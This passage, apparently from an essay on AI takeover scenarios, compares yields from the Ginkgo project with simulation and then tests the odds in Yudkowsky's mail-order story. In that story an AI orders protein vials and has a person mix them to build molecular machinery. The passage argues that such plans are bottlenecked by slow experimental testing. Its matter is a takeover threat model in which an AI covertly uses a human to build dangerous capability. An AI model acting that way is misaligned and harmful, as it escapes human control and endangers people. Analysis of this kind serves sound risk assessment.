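In the Ginkgo project, the mixture that yielded 3.04 grams a litre in small tubes yielded only 0.29 grams a litre in the robots' plates. Smith and colleagues think the shape of the container and the supply of oxygen probably explain the difference. A simulation that included every ingredient but ignored the container could have been wrong by a factor of ten, and only an experiment would have revealed the error.

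Simulation can still save a lot of time by ruling out bad designs. If it cut the ten dependent rounds to three, the work would take nine days instead of 30. But Kelly points out that people have to test the simulation too, and those tests run at the speed of the process it simulates.

The mail-order scenario allows almost no testing. Suppose the molecular machine needs ten different proteins, and each design has an even chance of working. The chance that all ten work in the first delivery is 1 in 1,024. If the AI orders seven versions of each protein, the chance that at least one version of every protein works rises to about 92%. But finding the working versions among the 70 vials requires a laboratory that can measure the results, and in Yudkowsky's story the AI has only a person who mixes vials.
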